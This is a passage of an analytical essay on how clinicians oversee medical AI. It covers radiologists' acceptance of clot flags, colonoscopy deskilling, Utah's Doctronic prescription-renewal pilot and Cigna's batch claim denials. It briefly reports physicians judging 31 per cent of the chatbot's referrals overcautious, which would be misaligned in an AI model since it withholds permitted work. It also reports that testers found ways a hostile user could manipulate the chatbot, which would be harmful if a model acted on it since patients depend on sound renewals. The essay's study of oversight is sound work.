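Radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's positive results and 97 per cent of its negative ones. The 97 per cent is an average that counts each radiologist equally, whether they read seven scans or a thousand. Counted by scan, agreement with negative results was about 98 per cent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones.

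The observed gap could arise even if the AI had no influence on radiologists, because two readers who never saw each other's work would produce much the same pattern. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the radiologist and the AI each find 90 of those clots and wrongly report one in 10 of the other 900 patients. If their errors are unrelated, the radiologist will agree with about 81 per cent of the AI's positive results and 98 per cent of its negative ones. Agreement is higher on negative results because most patients have no clot.

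### Why rejections fell

The change over time is less likely to be a coincidence. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's positive results in the first year after it arrived and about 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They overruled 2 to 3 per cent of its negative results throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking the flags carefully (automation bias). Hospital incentives to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits may also have contributed. Other explanations are also consistent with the records. The table shows what each predicts.

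| Explanation | What should happen to rejections | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Radiologists reject fewer correct flags but as many wrong ones | A panel rereads a sample of flagged scans without seeing the AI's result or the report |
| Automation bias | They reject fewer of both | The same panel, or a few false flags that someone intercepts before the report goes out |
| Fear of liability | They accept flags they privately doubt | Their own estimate of the chance of a clot, recorded before they sign |
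| Different radiologists | Each keeps to old habits, but sceptics leave and others arrive | Rates for the same people in both years |
| Different patients or software | Fewer flags are wrong to begin with | The current program rerun on the first year's scans |

The last two rows matter because much else changed between the two periods. The health system had 309 signing radiologists before the AI was introduced and 187 while it was in use. The share of scans from emergency patients rose from 56 to 75 per cent, and the first year included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The platform's interface also improved, although its core functions reportedly stayed the same.

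The diagnosis rate also gives a reason not to assume automation bias. The AI flagged about 107 of every 1,000 scans. If radiologists had simply begun to approve another 18 per cent of those flags, which they used to reject, they would have added about 19 diagnoses to the usual 100 or so, unless something else pushed the total down. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report no discernible change in that total. This evidence is weak because the monthly diagnosis rate varied between 7 and 14 per cent.

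### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others rejected almost none of them. In the first year, the most sceptical 5 per cent each rejected about 65 per cent or more. That threshold fell to 30 per cent by year two and rose to about 50 per cent by year five, while the median radiologist's rejection rate fell from around 20 per cent to zero.

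Part of this spread is probably due to chance. The median radiologist read between five and six of these scans a month, so the AI would flag about seven of them in a year. If every radiologist had the same 12 per cent chance of rejecting a flag, about four in ten of those with seven flags would reject none, and a few would reject three or more. Differences in radiologists' override rates over a single year would therefore partly reflect chance, and so would any ranking a department based on them.

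Women overruled 11.6 per cent of positive results and men 18.0 per cent. Years of experience made no clear difference to this rate, although experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were better at resisting wrong suggestions. Both findings can be true because an experienced radiologist can reject as many flags as a less experienced colleague but choose better which ones to reject.

The platform also recorded whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image before signing. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by how often each did this.

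| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with positive results |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The first and last groups rejected flags equally often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who seldom looked at the AI's evidence may have relied on their own reading ("passive bypass"), while those who looked most may have found faults in the evidence ("active vetting"). The cursor data don't establish either explanation. A radiologist can see an image without hovering over it, and the last group may have hovered more because they had already disagreed and wanted to know why.

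For the typical radiologist, nearly every alert arrived after she had opened the scan. In principle, this gave her time to form her own view first. The log doesn't record that view, so nobody can count how often an alert changed it.

The other time records are even less informative about attention. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues treat as evidence that radiologists did not rush. But that time also includes the wait for the scanner and the queue, so a radiologist could cut her reading from ten minutes to five without noticeably changing an average of more than three hours. Over the same period, the average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, and patients' death rates stayed about the same.

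### What the follow-up scans can settle

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had a second scan within 30 days, which offers a partial check on whether the radiologist or the AI was right. The most useful cases are those where the two disagreed, but the published percentages imply only about 48 patients in whom the radiologist alone had diagnosed a clot and about 26 in whom the AI alone had.

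| First scan | Second scan: both found a clot | Only the radiologist did | Only the AI did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist diagnosed a clot | 15% | 31% | 0% | 54% |
| Only the AI flagged a clot | 31% | 4% | 0% | 65% |

A clear second scan is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong, so the 54 per cent is not a reliable measure of the share of overrides that were mistakes. A patient whose radiologist diagnoses a clot normally receives blood thinners, and the clot may have gone by the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot the first time, they both found one again in only 36 per cent of patients who returned.

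The 31 per cent in the second row, about eight patients, is more troubling. The AI flagged a clot and the radiologist rejected the flag, but both reported a clot on a second scan within a month. The radiologist may have missed the clot the first time, or a new one may have formed in a patient already at risk. In about 17 patients, neither found a clot on the second scan, which is consistent with a false flag, but a small clot could also have dissolved.

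Patients who return are also unusual, because someone was worried enough to order another scan. Physicians rescanned about 9 per cent of patients whose radiologist had overruled a negative AI result, and 3.5 per cent of those in whom both the AI and the radiologist had found nothing. The comparison leaves out any clot that both missed if it caused no further symptoms or killed the patient before a second scan. These records cannot yet show how the AI affects radiologists' skill or patients' outcomes, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate both effects from its staggered introduction.

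### Finding polyps without the AI

A physician can overrule an AI that has missed something only if they can still find it themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined whether that ability declines after physicians use AI. In late 2021, 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, began using an AI that marks polyps on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether they had the AI's help. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

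The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the physician finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the later period.

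The proposed explanation is that endoscopists who get used to waiting for a mark on the screen search less actively when there isn't one. But the number of colonoscopies at the centres also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the endoscopists may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, and there was no comparison centre without AI.

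The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the endoscopists had achieved without AI a few months earlier. This raises another doubt, because if lost skill were the only cause, the AI should have made up for much of that loss. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower the rates both with and without AI.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. A change in habit is more plausible, and might reverse as quickly. The study is a warning about reliance, but it doesn't prove that these physicians could no longer find what they used to. A hospital could investigate by randomly scheduling some sessions without AI over several years and tracking the same endoscopists throughout. These sessions would also show whether its physicians could still correct the AI.

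### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has a plan to reduce physicians' review of an AI in stages. Deseret News (2026) reported that on 6 January 2026 the state announced a 12-month pilot with the company Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. Utah law reserves this task for licensed professionals, but the state agreed not to enforce that law against the pilot.

A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The AI checks her prescription against a national pharmacy database. It may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

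The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic had signed the terms the previous October. The text, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
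| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

In the first phase, physicians keep final authority. In the second, a physician who disagrees can only try to reach a patient who may already be taking the pills. The third phase is a standing delegation of authority to the AI system, with spot checks.

Some accounts, including ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, describe the first phase as 250 decisions for each class of drug, but the signed agreement sets the number at 250 patients in all. The agreement lists drugs from at least nine classes, so 250 decisions per class would require well over 2,000 reviews. It lists about 190 drugs, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and some drugs could reach the second phase without a physician having reviewed a single renewal.

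In every phase, the AI must pass doubtful cases to a physician, such as those with conflicting information, a newer prescription in the database with a different dose, or symptoms that suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The weakness of this deferral is that the AI has to recognise the doubt. Dr Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that the drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* If the patient doesn't know about the ulcer and the AI's questions don't reveal it, neither has a reason to call a physician.

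### The medical board's request

The licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. At their March meeting, members questioned Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office. Smith told Boyd he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). In a letter of 20 April (some press reports date it to March), the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

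The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the head of professional licensing wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They also wrote that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase could begin. On that reading, the physicians' review does not automatically end at the 250th patient.

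This also explains why accounts from January and July seem to disagree. In January, Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) described an AI that sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, with people overseeing only the early renewals. In July, Constantin wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) that the state had let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor, while KSL carried the Associated Press report that doctors were reviewing all renewals. The first two describe what the agreement eventually permits, and the last describes what was happening in July, when doctors approved renewals without meeting the patients.

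### What the pilot's figures show

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team had found ways that a hostile user might manipulate the system.

TechTarget summarised later figures on the physicians' reviews. The AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and referred the other 28 to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. They considered 69 per cent of the referrals appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious.

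Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure, with 97 per cent of renewals found appropriate by at least one of two physicians. But the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9 per cent of them, only about 83 per cent of all renewals would have had two approvals.

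Both figures depend on which questions the AI asked, because physicians judged each renewal from the information it had gathered and, as with g-AMIE, could easily overlook a missing question. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. A reviewer could then compare what the patient told the chatbot with their doctor's notes.

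The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the AI is safe without a physician. Using these rates to decide when to end physician review creates another problem, because reviewers who stop reading carefully agree with the AI more often. Their carelessness would therefore look like progress towards autonomy. Officials could check for this by planting some unsuitable renewals in the physicians' queue.

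The referrals give the company a reason to make the system less cautious. Dr Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Each such adjustment would leave fewer cases for physicians to decide. The state's office called overcaution welcome in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

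### The position by late 2026

In October 2026, physicians were still approving every renewal in advance, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Doctronic had said in July that it expected to move to full automation soon. Utah kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November. Under the signed terms, the first 12 months ended in late October, and the pilot could be extended once, by up to a year. So far, the Utah record covers renewals that an AI proposes and physicians decide on, so it contains no evidence about autonomous renewal.

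Utah has meanwhile extended the approach with three more pilots, announced on 5 October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In one, Nolla Health's app chooses acne creams for new patients. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, checks the next 400 patients' weekly after they are issued, and then checks at least 10 per cent each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, had warned in May that designs of this kind make human review episodic rather than continuous.

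Nolla's prescriptions will each carry a clinician's name, though no clinician writes them. Doctronic's agreement similarly shields a provider from professional discipline if they are only the "named prescriber" and have no contact with the patient. That protects clinicians from some of the blame for decisions they didn't make, but a pharmacist who reads the name could assume the clinician had considered the case. Doctronic at least has to tell pharmacists that an AI produced the renewal.

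### Signatures at Cigna

American health insurance provides an extreme example of physicians signing decisions they hardly looked at. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a program at the insurer Cigna that compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepts for it. Claims that didn't match went to Cigna's doctors, who could reject them in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The average doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any one claim, but it is too short for the doctors to have opened most patients' files. In this case, the time record is enough to distinguish sign-off from review, whatever the override rate was.

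Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It added that the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that patients and doctors can resubmit or appeal. Patients may still have to pay the bill. In July 2023, some patients sued in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*), arguing that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim.
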